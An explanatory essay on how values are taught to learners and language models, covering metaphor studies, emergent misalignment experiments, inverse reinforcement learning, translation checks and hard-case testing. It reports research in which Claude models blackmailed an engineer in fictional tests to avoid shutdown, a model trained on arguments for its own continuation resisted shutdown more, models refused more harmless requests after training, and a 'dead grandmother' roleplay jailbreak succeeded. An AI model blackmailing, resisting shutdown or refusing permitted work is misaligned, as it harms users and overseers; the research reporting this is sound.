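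Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion had changed since their first experiments. People no longer sorted the suggested policies into enforcement and reform in the same way, so the old scoring could hide a real effect. They ran new, separate surveys to find out how people now classified the policies, then repeated the experiment and found the effect again. Updating the scoring this way was reasonable. But an effect that appears or disappears depending on how a few policies are classified can't be very strong, and their reply doesn't explain why Steen's readers reacted to the plain version much as they did to the metaphors.

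Van Stee's 2018 meta-analysis of studies comparing metaphorical messages with literal ones found that the metaphorical messages were slightly more persuasive. The correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.12, so the type of message explained less than 1% of the variation in how persuaded people were. If we picked one reader of each type at random, the reader of the metaphorical message would be more persuaded about 55% of the time.

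Another meta-analysis covered only political messages and distinguished between metaphorical words and metaphorical ideas. A report can treat an election as a race in words, by saying that the candidates are "neck and neck", or only as an idea, by concentrating on who is ahead. Metaphorical words changed readers' beliefs about an issue and their attitudes to it, while metaphorical ideas changed only their beliefs. The original crime experiments did not qualify because they had no literal version for comparison.

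These experiments don't show whether metaphors help people *understand*. They measured how much a message persuaded readers, and a comparison can persuade by making the issue clearer or by obscuring an objection. Suppose a teacher tells a learner that lying is poison, and it then condemns every lie. She has changed its opinion of lying, but she hasn't shown that it knows what is wrong with lying or that it would make an exception for someone who lies to hide a refugee.

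The small average effect may also be a poor guide to how a metaphor affects a learner new to the subject. Most adults in these experiments already had opinions about crime and politics, which limited how much a single word could sway them. A learner that first hears of crime as a beast has no earlier view, so the metaphor could affect it more. This is only a guess, because nobody has tested it on a mind that lacks the concept.

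### Metaphors that spread lessons

A language model trained further on bad advice about one subject may start to give bad advice about others, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Metaphors connect one subject with another, and the text that models learn from is full of them, so they might contribute to this effect. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea.

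They started with 19,000 pieces of medical advice that sounded innocent but were harmful. Another model marked 49,772 metaphors in this advice, and the researchers blanked them out. For comparison, they made a second version with the same number of randomly chosen words or word fragments blanked out. They trained copies of a model on each version and asked the copies about subjects other than medicine. These are the percentages of answers that an AI grader placed in the two most harmful of five categories:

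| Model | Questions | Random text blanked | Metaphors blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Law | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Common misconceptions | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Security | 37.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Law | 47.0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Common misconceptions | 50.8% | 46.0% |

The effect was much weaker in the smaller model. Because the two models come from different developers, Hu and colleagues also tested a smaller Qwen model on the legal questions. Blanking the metaphors reduced its harmful answers from 13.3% to 10.7%, a fall of about a fifth, compared with nearly a third for the larger Qwen model.

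One of their examples suggests how a metaphor could connect two subjects. "Bypass" originally described going round a physical obstacle. Medical advice may use it for getting round a precaution, and security advice for getting round a control. They found a feature in the model that responds to evading detection or controls, whatever the subject. Without the metaphors, training changed such general features less, but it changed features tied to the medical advice as much or more. This fits the idea that metaphors help a model learn a general lesson where it might otherwise have learned one specific to the subject.

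In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on 42,700 ordinary poems before training them on harmful advice. The poems were unrelated to the advice, but they made the larger Qwen model give harmful answers much more often. After training on harmful medical advice, 60.4% of its answers to legal questions were harmful with the poems, compared with 23.8% without them. For security questions, the figures were 53.8% and 24.5%.

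Poems differ from other text in more than their metaphors, so the researchers also trained the DeepSeek model on poems with the metaphors blanked out. After further training on harmful legal advice, the model gave harmful answers to 7.0% of security questions if it had not been trained on poems, 12.9% if it had been trained on the blanked poems and 16.4% if it had been trained on the full ones. For medical questions, the figures were 24.4%, 28.5% and 33.8%. The metaphors therefore account for about a third to a little over half of the increase. Some of the rest may come from the extra training itself, because the comparison models were not trained on any other text in place of the poems.

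The masking experiment has weaknesses too. On a standard test, only 49% of the words the detector marked as metaphors were metaphors, and it missed more than half of the metaphors present. Missed metaphors would make the measured effect too small, as Hu and colleagues argue, but the false alarms are more worrying. A metaphor detector will often pick out vivid verbs and phrases, while random blanking will often remove words such as "the". Blanking the vivid words might simply make the advice harder to learn from. The researchers could have checked this by comparing how much harmful medical advice each copy gave, but they report results only for other subjects.

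They also report the same 47.1% for a model trained for equally long on the medical advice, without mentioning any blanking, so it is unclear whether random blanking had any effect. Errors by the AI grader are less of a concern. People who checked a sample of its ratings found that it exaggerated the harm more often for the copies trained without metaphors, which would have hidden part of the difference. The results are reasonable evidence that something in the metaphorical passages helps harmful lessons spread, at least in one larger model.

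Metaphors may also help good lessons spread to other subjects. The researchers took a model that had learned to give harmful advice and retrained it on ten examples of good medical advice. When parts of the examples were blanked out at random, the model gave answers in the most harmful category to 16.5% of questions on other subjects. When the metaphors were removed instead, it did so for 24.5%. With 100 examples, the rates were closer, at 9.0% and 10.5%. Metaphors may therefore help most when there are few examples to teach from.

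The choice of metaphor may matter too. One good example, which the model read just before answering, originally said that fitness was a journey and not a two-week sprint. When the researchers changed the journey to a voyage across the Pacific, the proportion of answers in the most harmful category rose from 20% to 40%. In another example, they replaced the body's "warning system" with a car's "check engine light", and the proportion fell from 40% to 20%. These changes are large, but each comes from rewriting a single sentence, which is too little evidence to conclude that either kind of metaphor generally has the same effect.

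If this work holds up, a metaphor may affect more than the value a teacher is using it to explain. A teacher who tells a learner that a promise is a debt wants to change how the learner thinks about promises. But the learner may also start to think differently about debts, and become reluctant to let anyone write one off.

### Correcting one metaphor with another

A teacher can guard against some of these distortions. In the crime experiments, the beast metaphor had little influence on readers who had already seen the facts, so she could describe a case plainly before introducing a metaphor. She could also describe the same case again with a different metaphor. If the learner recommends prison when crime is called a beast and schools when it is called a virus, it is relying on the metaphor more than on the facts about the city.

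When a learner might mistake a metaphor for doctrine, a teacher can follow Keesing's advice in reverse and tell the learner what people do. For example, people talk about having dignity, but they never weigh it, store it or leave it to their children. This helps with errors the teacher can foresee, but it gives the learner little to replace the literal reading, so the learner may keep using it.

Rand Spiro and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* (1989). They were concerned that medical students often learn a difficult subject through one good analogy and then can't get beyond it. One of their examples compares a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. This helps explain how the fibre produces force, because it contains many tiny arms that pull. But the arms don't pull in time as rowers do, and the fibre gets shorter instead of moving along like a boat.

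Spiro and colleagues keep the rowers and add two more analogies. The first is a turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together when someone turns it, which shows how the fibre shortens. The second is a woven finger trap, which narrows as it lengthens and can stretch only so far. Students learn what to take from each analogy and what to ignore. Three analogies can be safer than one because each new one corrects a particular mistake that the earlier ones encourage.

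The same method might work for dignity. The teacher could begin by calling it a possession, which explains how guards can wrong a prisoner by taking something that is his. To stop the learner from trading one man's dignity for another's, she could add that it is like a military rank. A captain can't sell his rank, and soldiers must salute him whether or not they like him. But ranks are unequal, and an army can demote people. So she might say that dignity is also like a vote, because the rich have no more votes than the poor.

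The comparison to votes can mislead too, since children can't vote and some countries take the vote away from prisoners. The teacher would have to explain that children have dignity and prisoners keep it. But by then the learner would have several metaphors to compare, and it would know to ask where they disagreed. With only the first metaphor, it would have had no reason to doubt that dignity can pass from one person to another.

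## Teaching values by example

A teacher who can't find a good definition or metaphor can show the learner cases instead. She might describe twenty acts, say which ones are cruel, and let the learner work out the rest. She doesn't have to put the value into words this way, but the same examples can fit more than one idea of cruelty.

Suppose a teacher uses twenty examples to teach a learner which acts are cruel. The learner records five yes-or-no facts about each act: whether it hurt someone, whether the person meant it, whether the other party agreed, whether it served some purpose, and whether anyone enjoyed it. These facts can combine in 32 ways. If the twenty examples all have different combinations, 12 combinations remain, and the learner could count each of them as cruel or not. That leaves 2¹², or 4,096, rules that fit all the examples. If the learner records a sixth fact, about 17.6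 trillion rules fit the same examples. Quine described a similar problem, in which a linguist who hears "gavagai" when a rabbit appears can't tell from that alone whether the word means a rabbit or a part of one.

No learner treats all these rules as equally likely. It tends to give similar cases the same answer, and which cases seem similar depends on its concepts. Rane and colleagues mention an AI system that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. The system fitted its examples well, but it grouped them by scenery.

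Language models fill gaps in the same way. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model on maths solutions that ended with a boxed answer, hoping it would learn to box every final answer. But the examples fitted the rule "box the answers to maths questions" just as well, and the model boxed only 10.3% of its answers to questions on other subjects, such as what gift to buy.

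A few examples can still be enough for a learner that considers only a narrow range of rules. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) used twenty of a person's moral choices to predict that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the twenty examples was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. Language models given the same examples in a prompt improved little or not at all.

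### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

The learner can also watch people act, without anyone labelling the cases. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers from someone's actions the rewards that would make those actions sensible. If a man leaves his spinach uneaten at home, an observer can infer that he dislikes it and predict that he won't order it in a restaurant. An observer that only copied his behaviour at home couldn't predict what he would do in a restaurant.

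The observer considers different possible rewards, *R*, and asks how well each explains the path it saw:

P(*R* | path) ∝ P(path | *R*) × P(*R*)

The second-to-last term is the chance that a good planner with those rewards would take that path, and the last term is how likely those rewards seemed beforehand. The standard method allows for occasional slips but assumes the person knows how the world works.

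Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, drop that assumption. People have limited attention, so they plan on a *construal*, a simplified picture of the situation, which may leave out something important. A pedestrian who doesn't know what a bike lane is may stand in one while waiting to cross. An observer that assumes he knows will conclude that he wants a bicycle to hit him. In *inverse construal*, the observer therefore infers the rewards and the construal, *C*, together:

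P(*R*, *C* | path) ∝ P(path | *R*, *C*) × P(*R*, *C*)

The standard method relies on something like Davidson's principle of charity, while inverse construal is closer to Grandy's principle of humanity.

### Alice and the bakery

Their main example is Alice, who is looking for a cup of coffee. She much prefers a small bakery with delicious coffee and her favourite pastry to a fast food restaurant where she will have to queue and pay too much. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building. Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the fast food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast food restaurant.

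Suppose an observer using inverse construal starts out thinking that Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know about the building or not, which makes four equally likely possibilities. Her trip to the fast food restaurant rules out only one, that she prefers the bakery and knows how to reach it. She prefers the bakery in one of the remaining three, so the observer gives that preference a probability of one third, whereas the standard method gives it zero. If Alice later visits a part of town where both places are on the open street and chooses the bakery, the observer can conclude that she preferred it all along and didn't know about the building.

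Rane and colleagues tested the two methods in three *grid worlds*, simple maps made of squares. Blue blocks stood for buildings, and lighter squares called notches stood for ways through them. Simulated walkers headed for a pink goal or a yellow one. In the four scenarios, the walker preferred either pink or yellow and either did or didn't understand notches. Both methods did well when the walker understood notches. The hard scenario had a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and so reached the pink goal in only one of the three grids. The standard method wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

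They then showed the same routes to 100 people. In the hard scenario, 70% correctly said that the walker preferred pink, and in each of the other scenarios at least 98% were right. People's judgements about preferences correlated with the joint method's at 0.97 and with the standard method's at 0.76.

Those correlations rest on only four scenarios. The instructions also told people that some walkers might not be paying attention to notches, and that all of them would choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. So the study shows that people can allow for someone's ignorance when they know what the person might have missed, but not that they would think of it unprompted. The researchers had also given the joint method this information about notches, and they admit that real situations contain countless features a person might overlook.

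A learner that allows for ignorance also has more ways to explain what people do. A man who smokes may not know the risks, or he may know them and enjoy smoking. The learner needs more evidence to choose between these explanations, and some kinds of ignorance leave very little. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers who tended to overlook different things and tried to infer each driver's tendencies from 125 trips. Their estimates were better for traffic cones than for parked cars. A driver lost 10 points for hitting a cone, but hitting a parked car lost 100 and ended the trip, so even a driver inclined to ignore parked cars usually noticed one in the way. A learner may have similar trouble finding out what people tend to overlook if they rarely overlook it when the consequences are serious.

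### How much a mistaken construal can cost

A learner that misreads someone's values may go on to act on the mistake. Rane and colleagues give a limit on how much worse it could do on the real task if it ignored the person's construal:

gap ≤ [*γ* × *R*max / (1 − *γ*)²] × *d*

The discount, *γ*, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. *R*max is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. The mismatch, *d*, measures how far the person's picture of the world is from the truth. For each action, we add up the absolute differences between the true and imagined probabilities of each outcome, and *d* is the largest of these totals.

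Suppose the discount is 0.9, the maximum reward is 1 and the mismatch is 0.02. Alice's picture would be this far off if she thought that a door which always opens gets stuck one time in a hundred. Then:

[0.9 × 1 / (0.1)²] × 0.02 = 1.8

The gap is at most 1.8, on a task where the best possible total is 10. But the actual gap could be zero if, for example, Alice is wrong about a door that nobody needs to use.

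The ceiling is more useful for small misunderstandings than for large ones. In the bakery story, Alice thinks she can't walk through the building, but she can. The outcome she expects and the real one don't overlap, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible. The formula then puts the ceiling on the gap at 180, although no two ways of acting on this task can differ by more than 20. For a case like hers, the simulations are better evidence of harm than the formula.

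### Whether human-like similarity judgements help

Even if the person giving the examples overlooks nothing, the learner may see them differently because it has a different sense of what is similar. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, imagine a robot assistant whose owner penalises it for stealing candy. The owner also wants it to avoid similar acts without trying each one first.

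They work out what happens when a learner scores a new act by its similarity to acts it already knows about. In the simplest case, it has two examples with scores *y*₁ and *y*₂:

predicted score = *s* × (*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *p*)

Here *s* is the similarity of the new act to each example, and *p* is the similarity of the examples to each other. Suppose the robot has received a score of −1 each for stealing candy and stealing a pen, and *p* is 0.6. Its owner thinks taking coins from a coat is much like both, with *s* at 0.8, which gives a score of −1. A robot that sorts acts by the objects involved might put *s* at 0.1 and score the new theft at −0.125, treating it as nearly harmless.

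To test this, Wynn and colleagues collected people's ratings of 50 acts and their judgements of which acts were alike. They also collected similarity judgements from about 20 language models and gave each model's judgements to a simple learner. Each learner spent 1,000 rounds choosing among 25 of the acts and receiving scores based on the human ratings, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Learners with more human-like similarity judgements earned higher scores and chose fewer acts that people considered bad, both during learning and afterwards.

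The researchers repeated the test with ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. Human-like similarity reliably improved choices among new acts for every rating except how difficult an act is. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. When they instead rewarded the learner for choosing acts with long descriptions, human-like similarity was no longer the best guide. This suggests that it helps with human values in particular, rather than making learners better at everything. But all 50 acts came from one collection of examples about justice, and the ratings were averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

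*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) found that models learned best from a few examples when their representations were either very similar to people's or very different, and worst when they were in between. That study tested classification, while Wynn and colleagues tested learning from human value judgements, where it is easier to see why human-like representations would help.

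Developers can also directly teach a model which acts people judge alike. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, taught four models the same 251,334 moral judgements in two ways. The standard method trained a model to prefer the right answer when asked whether an act was moral. The other adjusted the model's internal activity instead of its answers, so that acts people judged alike would produce similar activity.

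After training on answers, the models soon answered 69% to 78% of the moral questions correctly, but which acts they represented as similar barely changed. Training on similarities brought those similarities closer to people's, raising the correlation from about 0.06 to between 0.24 and 0.28, but improved the answers only slightly. Li and colleagues then tested the models with disguised harmful requests, such as asking a model to play a dead grandmother who tells forbidden information as a bedtime story. On one test, these attacks worked on Qwen3-8B 26.2% of the time before this training, 14.7% after training on similarities, and 37.6% after training on answers. The attacks' success rates on the other three models changed in the same directions.

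Part of the improvement may be due to caution, because the three Qwen models also refused more harmless requests after training on similarities. Training on randomly shuffled judgements also produced between a fifth and two thirds of the improvement on that test, although the researchers had picked the shuffled versions that happened to match human similarities best. Still, the comparison shows that a model can learn the right answers to many examples without learning to group the cases as people do.

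A teacher can't tell from the names of values how a model will group them. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time, from a set of 66, and measured how this changed their behaviour on the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would affect the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between a model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted this much better (0.45, when the best possible was about 0.89). Teaching a model empathy may therefore change its honesty too, and the model's internal activity would be a better guide to that risk than descriptions of the two values.

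### Examples compared with reasons

A teacher can narrow down the possible rules by explaining why an example counts. In the experiment with the robot, she could explain that taking the candy was wrong because it belonged to someone else. The robot would have a reason to treat the coins the same way, but only if it understood "belonged". *Show or Tell?* (2020) compared people who taught by demonstration with people who taught by explanation, and varied how much teacher and learner could both see. Explanation was more precise when it worked, but it depended far more on what they could both see. Demonstration was more reliable but left the learner to work out the reason for each action.

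Language models trained on human text share our words, so giving them reasons ought to help. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic, whose earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in similar situations. The rate of bad behaviour, averaged over three such tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the system in the examples also discussed the ethics of its actions, the rate fell to about 3%.

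Kutasov and colleagues then tried examples much less like the tests, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. These worked as well as the largest set of blackmail-style examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. In this case, training Claude to advise others also improved how it acted under pressure itself. The improvement depended heavily on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

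The examples with reasons may have differed from the others in more than the reasons. To produce them, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions on topics such as honesty and deferring to people, which could have changed what Claude did as well as how it explained itself.

In an outside test, de la Fuente and Conmy returned to the model that boxed its maths answers. When they added a sentence to each example saying that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the share of its answers to other questions that it boxed rose from 10.3% to 94.5%. That sentence states a rule but gives no reason for it. A sentence saying only that the question was one of a larger set also raised the share, to 62.5%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. So some of the benefit of adding reasons to examples may have nothing to do with what the reasons say.

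They also trained models on two more complicated traits. Models showed more concern for animals in new situations when their training examples gave reasons about animal suffering than when the examples gave the same advice for practical reasons. Giving reasons also strengthened an undesirable trait. A model trained on explicit arguments for its own continued operation argued more strongly against being shut down.

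Reasons on their own may have limited effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well in fictional scenarios, including why they rejected the alternative. The model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, but on tests that required it to carry out tasks, it behaved no better than a model not trained on the documents. In ordinary conversation, documents about AI systems behaving badly helped about as much as those about AI systems choosing well.

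Anthropic had better results with documents. Kutasov and colleagues combined stories about admirable AI systems with documents about Claude's principles and reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models and documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

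Teaching reasons isn't the only way to help models handle new cases. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of tests, including in areas they hadn't practised. The poor result from Anthropic's first 10,000 examples may therefore have more to do with those examples than with teaching by practice in general. Kutasov and colleagues themselves recommend using examples and principles together.

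A teacher with an unfamiliar value may want to know whether a model can learn to apply a principle it wasn't trained on. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trained models to reason about written principles, then gave them new ones in a prompt. In 66.8% to 86.9% of direct comparisons, these models followed the new principles better than models that had only been instructed to reflect. They had learned something more general than any one value. But the new principles were still written in ordinary language, so we can learn little from this result about values that ordinary language can't express.

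### A developer's written statement of values

Anthropic takes its principles from Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long public document that describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have and plays a central part in Claude's training. According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), an earlier version concentrated on explicit principles, while this one relies more on judgement in particular situations. Amanda Askell, one of its two lead authors, told Axios that Claude can show care for a person by saying something hard to hear without being harsh or mean.

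"Harsh", "mean" and "care" are thick concepts. Anthropic can use them without defining them because Claude has already read a vast number of examples of people using them. Each sentence of advice therefore depends on far more examples than any developer could write.

The document's ordinary wording also makes it hard to turn into separate lessons. Other researchers had divided it into 211 values. Liu and colleagues removed duplicates, values that were too vague, and values they couldn't test in a single episode, which left 66 for their experiments. Many qualities we want in an adviser, such as knowing when to drop a subject, show only over a longer acquaintance.

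Anthropic's method also has Claude help write its own training examples. To prepare their advice examples, Kutasov and colleagues divided the constitution into sections, and Claude wrote the dilemmas and revised the answers to fit. This produces thousands of careful examples cheaply. But if Claude's idea of care differs from ours in some unusual case, its examples will contain the same difference, and training on them will reinforce it.

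## Checking what the learner understood

After a lesson, the teacher has to find out what the learner took from it. She learns little by asking "Do you understand?", because a learner that has misunderstood will usually think it has understood. She needs checks whose results would be different if the learner had the wrong concept, though each of the usual ones misses some kinds of mistake.

### Back-translation

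The oldest check is to have someone translate the learner's version of the value back into the teacher's terms. Researchers who use the same questionnaire in several countries do this with two translators. One translates the English questionnaire into the other language, and the second, who hasn't seen the original, translates the result back. The researcher then compares the two English versions, which she can do without knowing the other language. If they differ, she asks the translators why and corrects the mistakes.

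The psychologist Richard Brislin made back-translation popular. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, tried it on Guam with 94 bilingual students, who translated or back-translated six essays in ten languages. He knew that two matching English versions don't prove that the translation between them is good, for three reasons that Coulthard (2013) sets out in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*. Both translators may rely on the same conventional pair of words, such as "amigo" and "friend", even where the two don't match. The first translator may keep the English grammar, which a bilingual can follow but other readers can't. The second translator may work out the meaning of a bad translation.

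The third problem matters most for values. Suppose a hospital's rule says that a nurse may take blood only if the patient consents, and the first translator chooses a word that means "doesn't object". The second translator has seen many hospital forms, guesses what this one said, and writes "consents". The two English versions match, but nurses who read the translation will think they may take blood from a sleeping patient. A less skilled translator would have written "doesn't object" and revealed the error.

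A language model can restore a lost meaning in the same way. It has read so many definitions of consent that it can give a good one when asked, regardless of what it would count as consent in practice. The models that defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme had this weakness.

Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation*, compared back-translation with checks by native speakers who read the translation itself. Back-translation found some real problems, but it missed many others and raised quite a few false alarms. Behr and Hanke (2019), in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, give an example of each. "Campaigning" by charities came back as "election campaigning", which revealed a real mistake. "Downhearted and depressed" came back as "low and depressed", which looks fine, but the German translation used *depressiv*, which is closer to the name of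 an illness. "A club, society or an association" came back as "an association, a collective or a federation", which wrongly suggested an error in the translation.

Behr and Hanke prefer to have two people translate separately and then settle the differences with a team that reads the target language. Coulthard, a medical translator, thinks expert translators don't need back-translation. In his trial, back-translation revealed nothing that two experts had not already discussed, and it missed many of the problems they had found. The trial covered only one questionnaire, and he has a professional interest in the answer, but his result agrees with Behr's.

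Brislin also proposed testing what people can do with a translation. They might answer questions about a passage or follow its instructions. In his experiment, people followed instructions to make a picture out of blue and green pieces of paper. Putting a green piece where a blue one belongs reveals a mistake that familiar wording could hide. To test an understanding of values, a teacher can instead ask the learner to judge a case.

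### Hamlet among the Tiv

*Shakespeare in the Bush*, published in the magazine *Natural History* in 1966, describes how the anthropologist Laura Bohannan told the plot of *Hamlet* to Tiv elders in West Africa who had asked her for a story. She had been reading the play while living among the Tiv, and was sure that it had only one possible interpretation, which would be obvious to anyone. The elders, who were the learners here, judged every case she gave them.

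Laura Bohannan expected her Tiv listeners to be shocked that Hamlet's uncle had married his brother's widow within about a month. "He did well," said her elderly host, because among the Tiv a younger brother marries the widow and becomes a father to her children. One of the host's wives thought two years of mourning was too long, since nobody would hoe the widow's farms.

The Tiv didn't believe that any part of a person outlives death, so they took the ghost of the dead chief for an omen sent by a witch. When Bohannan tried calling him a shadow, they told her that dead men cast no shadows. They believed that only witchcraft or the beings in the forest could have driven Hamlet mad. Only a relative in the male line could have bewitched him, which left his uncle as the suspect. They were appalled that Hamlet wanted to kill a man who was now his father, though they could excuse him if the uncle's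 witchcraft had driven him mad.

By the end the elders were telling the story themselves. One of them concluded that Laertes had drowned his sister Ophelia by witchcraft to sell her body and pay his gambling debts. Hamlet had jumped into the grave to stop him, so Laertes would want to kill Hamlet. When the elder asked if that was what had happened, Bohannan admitted that it was, "more or less". The old man congratulated her on telling a very good story "with very few mistakes", and offered to teach her the true meaning of others.

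The elders remembered the story, confidently applied moral concepts to it and correctly predicted what a character would do next. But they based the prediction on a motive that isn't in the play, and they thought the marriage that disgusts Hamlet was a kindness. A teacher who counted recall, confident use of moral concepts or correct prediction as proof of understanding would still have given them high marks.

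Bohannan wrote this as a comic story for a magazine, and she made it easier for the elders to reinterpret the plot by giving up on the ghost when they would not accept it. The story still shows why a teacher should not mistake agreement for understanding, since Bohannan learned much more from the elders' interruptions than from their praise at the end. A teacher can invite interruptions by asking learners to judge particular acts, such as whether the uncle did wrong to marry the widow, before asking what the story means.

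### A treaty in two languages

If nobody checks for a misunderstanding, it can outlast everyone involved. In February 1840, Captain William Hobson asked Māori chiefs in the north of New Zealand to sign the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The British had drafted it in English and then translated it into Māori. In the first article of the English version, the chiefs give the Queen "all the rights and powers of sovereignty" over their land. According to NZHistory, Māori had no direct equivalent for "sovereignty", because each chief had authority over his own area and nobody ruled the whole country.

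The translators used *kawanatanga*, a Māori version of the word "governance". According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti*, Māori knew the word from the New Testament, which applies it to figures such as Pontius Pilate, and from the Governor of New South Wales, whom they called *Kawana*. The second article promised that they would keep their *rangatiratanga*, the authority of a chief. A reader of the Māori text could therefore think that the chiefs were letting the British govern while they kept their own power. More than 500 Māori signed that text within the year, and only 39 chiefs signed a sheet in English.

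Back-translation might have caught the problem. The Waitangi Tribunal's modern *Translation of the te reo Māori text* translates *kawanatanga* as "government", where the treaty's English text has "sovereignty". According to a note, nothing in the signatories' experience could have led them to understand the word as sovereignty. But a translator in 1840 who knew what the British wanted could easily have translated it back as "sovereignty".

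Before signing, the chiefs asked whether the Governor would be above them or their equal. The Waitangi Tribunal's *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) reports that they were assured he would be their equal. Hobson and his agents described the treaty as giving Britain the power to control British subjects and so protect Māori. The chiefs' question gave the British a clear chance to check whether the chiefs understood "sovereignty" as they did. The museum Te Papa records that the missionary William Colenso, who was present at the time, feared Māori did not understand what they were signing.

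The Tribunal, which hears Māori claims under the treaty, concluded in 2014 that these chiefs had agreed to share power and had not given up the right to make law for their own people. This reversed its earlier reports, as the NZ Herald points out. The Tribunal did not say how the Crown acquired the sovereignty it exercises today. A second report on the same region made recommendations, which Te Ao Māori News (2025) notes are not legally binding. The argument was still going in October 2026, 186 years after the signing, when the deputy leader of the New Zealand First party promised a law to force Ngāpuhi, the country's largest tribe, into a single settlement. News Wire's *NZ First bill would force single Ngāpuhi Treaty settlement* (2026) reports that the bill would not mention the sovereignty of Ngāpuhi subtribes.

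### Testing by hard cases

A chief and a British official could have agreed about most of what a governor does, such as punishing drunken sailors. Their difference would have appeared only when someone asked whose law applied to the chief's own people. Asking random questions is a slow way to find cases like that.

Suppose a learner's concept of consent gives a different answer from ours in 2% of ordinary cases. If the teacher tries 100 cases at random, the chance that none of them reveals the difference is:

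0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

She therefore has about a 13% chance of giving full marks to a learner with the wrong concept. She would need 149 cases to bring that chance below 5%, and 228 to bring it below 1%.

An error rate of 2% might be tolerable in a learner that takes cases as they come, but it is more dangerous in one that searches for the best option. Suppose the clinic's system can ask Ines for an extra tube of blood in 200 ways, which vary in wording, time and place. It judges 196 of them as we would but wrongly accepts the other four, such as waking her at three in the morning, when she would agree to anything to be left alone. If it chose a way at random, it would wrong her one time in fifty. But if it chooses the way most likely to get a yes, one of those four may rank first, because they work by wearing down her ability to refuse. The system would then wrong her every time, even though it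 judges 98% of the options correctly.

Only some of the learner's mistakes lead its search to a bad option. If the learner wrongly rejected four harmless ways of asking, it would use one of the others and nobody would be worse off. The teacher should therefore worry most about bad options that the learner might score highly.

She can look for these with *hard cases*, which she designs so that a likely misunderstanding gives a different answer from the right one. Here she considers three things the learner might think consent is:

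| Case | Is it consent? | If consent were a signature | If it were agreement the learner can predict | If it were any yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines hears the facts and says yes, as expected, but signs nothing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ines is asleep and would certainly have agreed | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ines says yes and signs, as expected, because a porter has threatened to move her to a corridor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

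The third case catches all three misunderstandings, and the first two help show which one the learner has. Cases like these can replace many random ones. If a learner with the wrong concept gets 30% of the hard cases wrong, a test of ten hard cases will miss the problem only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰).

The teacher can write hard cases only for misunderstandings she can imagine, and a mind unlike hers may have others. She can partly get around this by asking the learner to produce the options it scores highest and having people who value consent judge them. The test cases then come from the learner's own search instead of her imagination.

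People also disagree about some hard cases. If half of them think that a tired patient's yes still counts as consent, the teacher can't mark the learner wrong for agreeing with either half. She might do better to test whether the learner can tell that the case is disputed.

### Asking the same question in two languages

In another of Brislin's tests, bilinguals answered a questionnaire partly in one language and partly in the other. He had to divide them into four groups because people who answer the same question twice may remember their first answer. An AI system can answer each time without any memory of its earlier answers, so a tester can give it any number of versions of the same dilemma and see whether its verdict changes.

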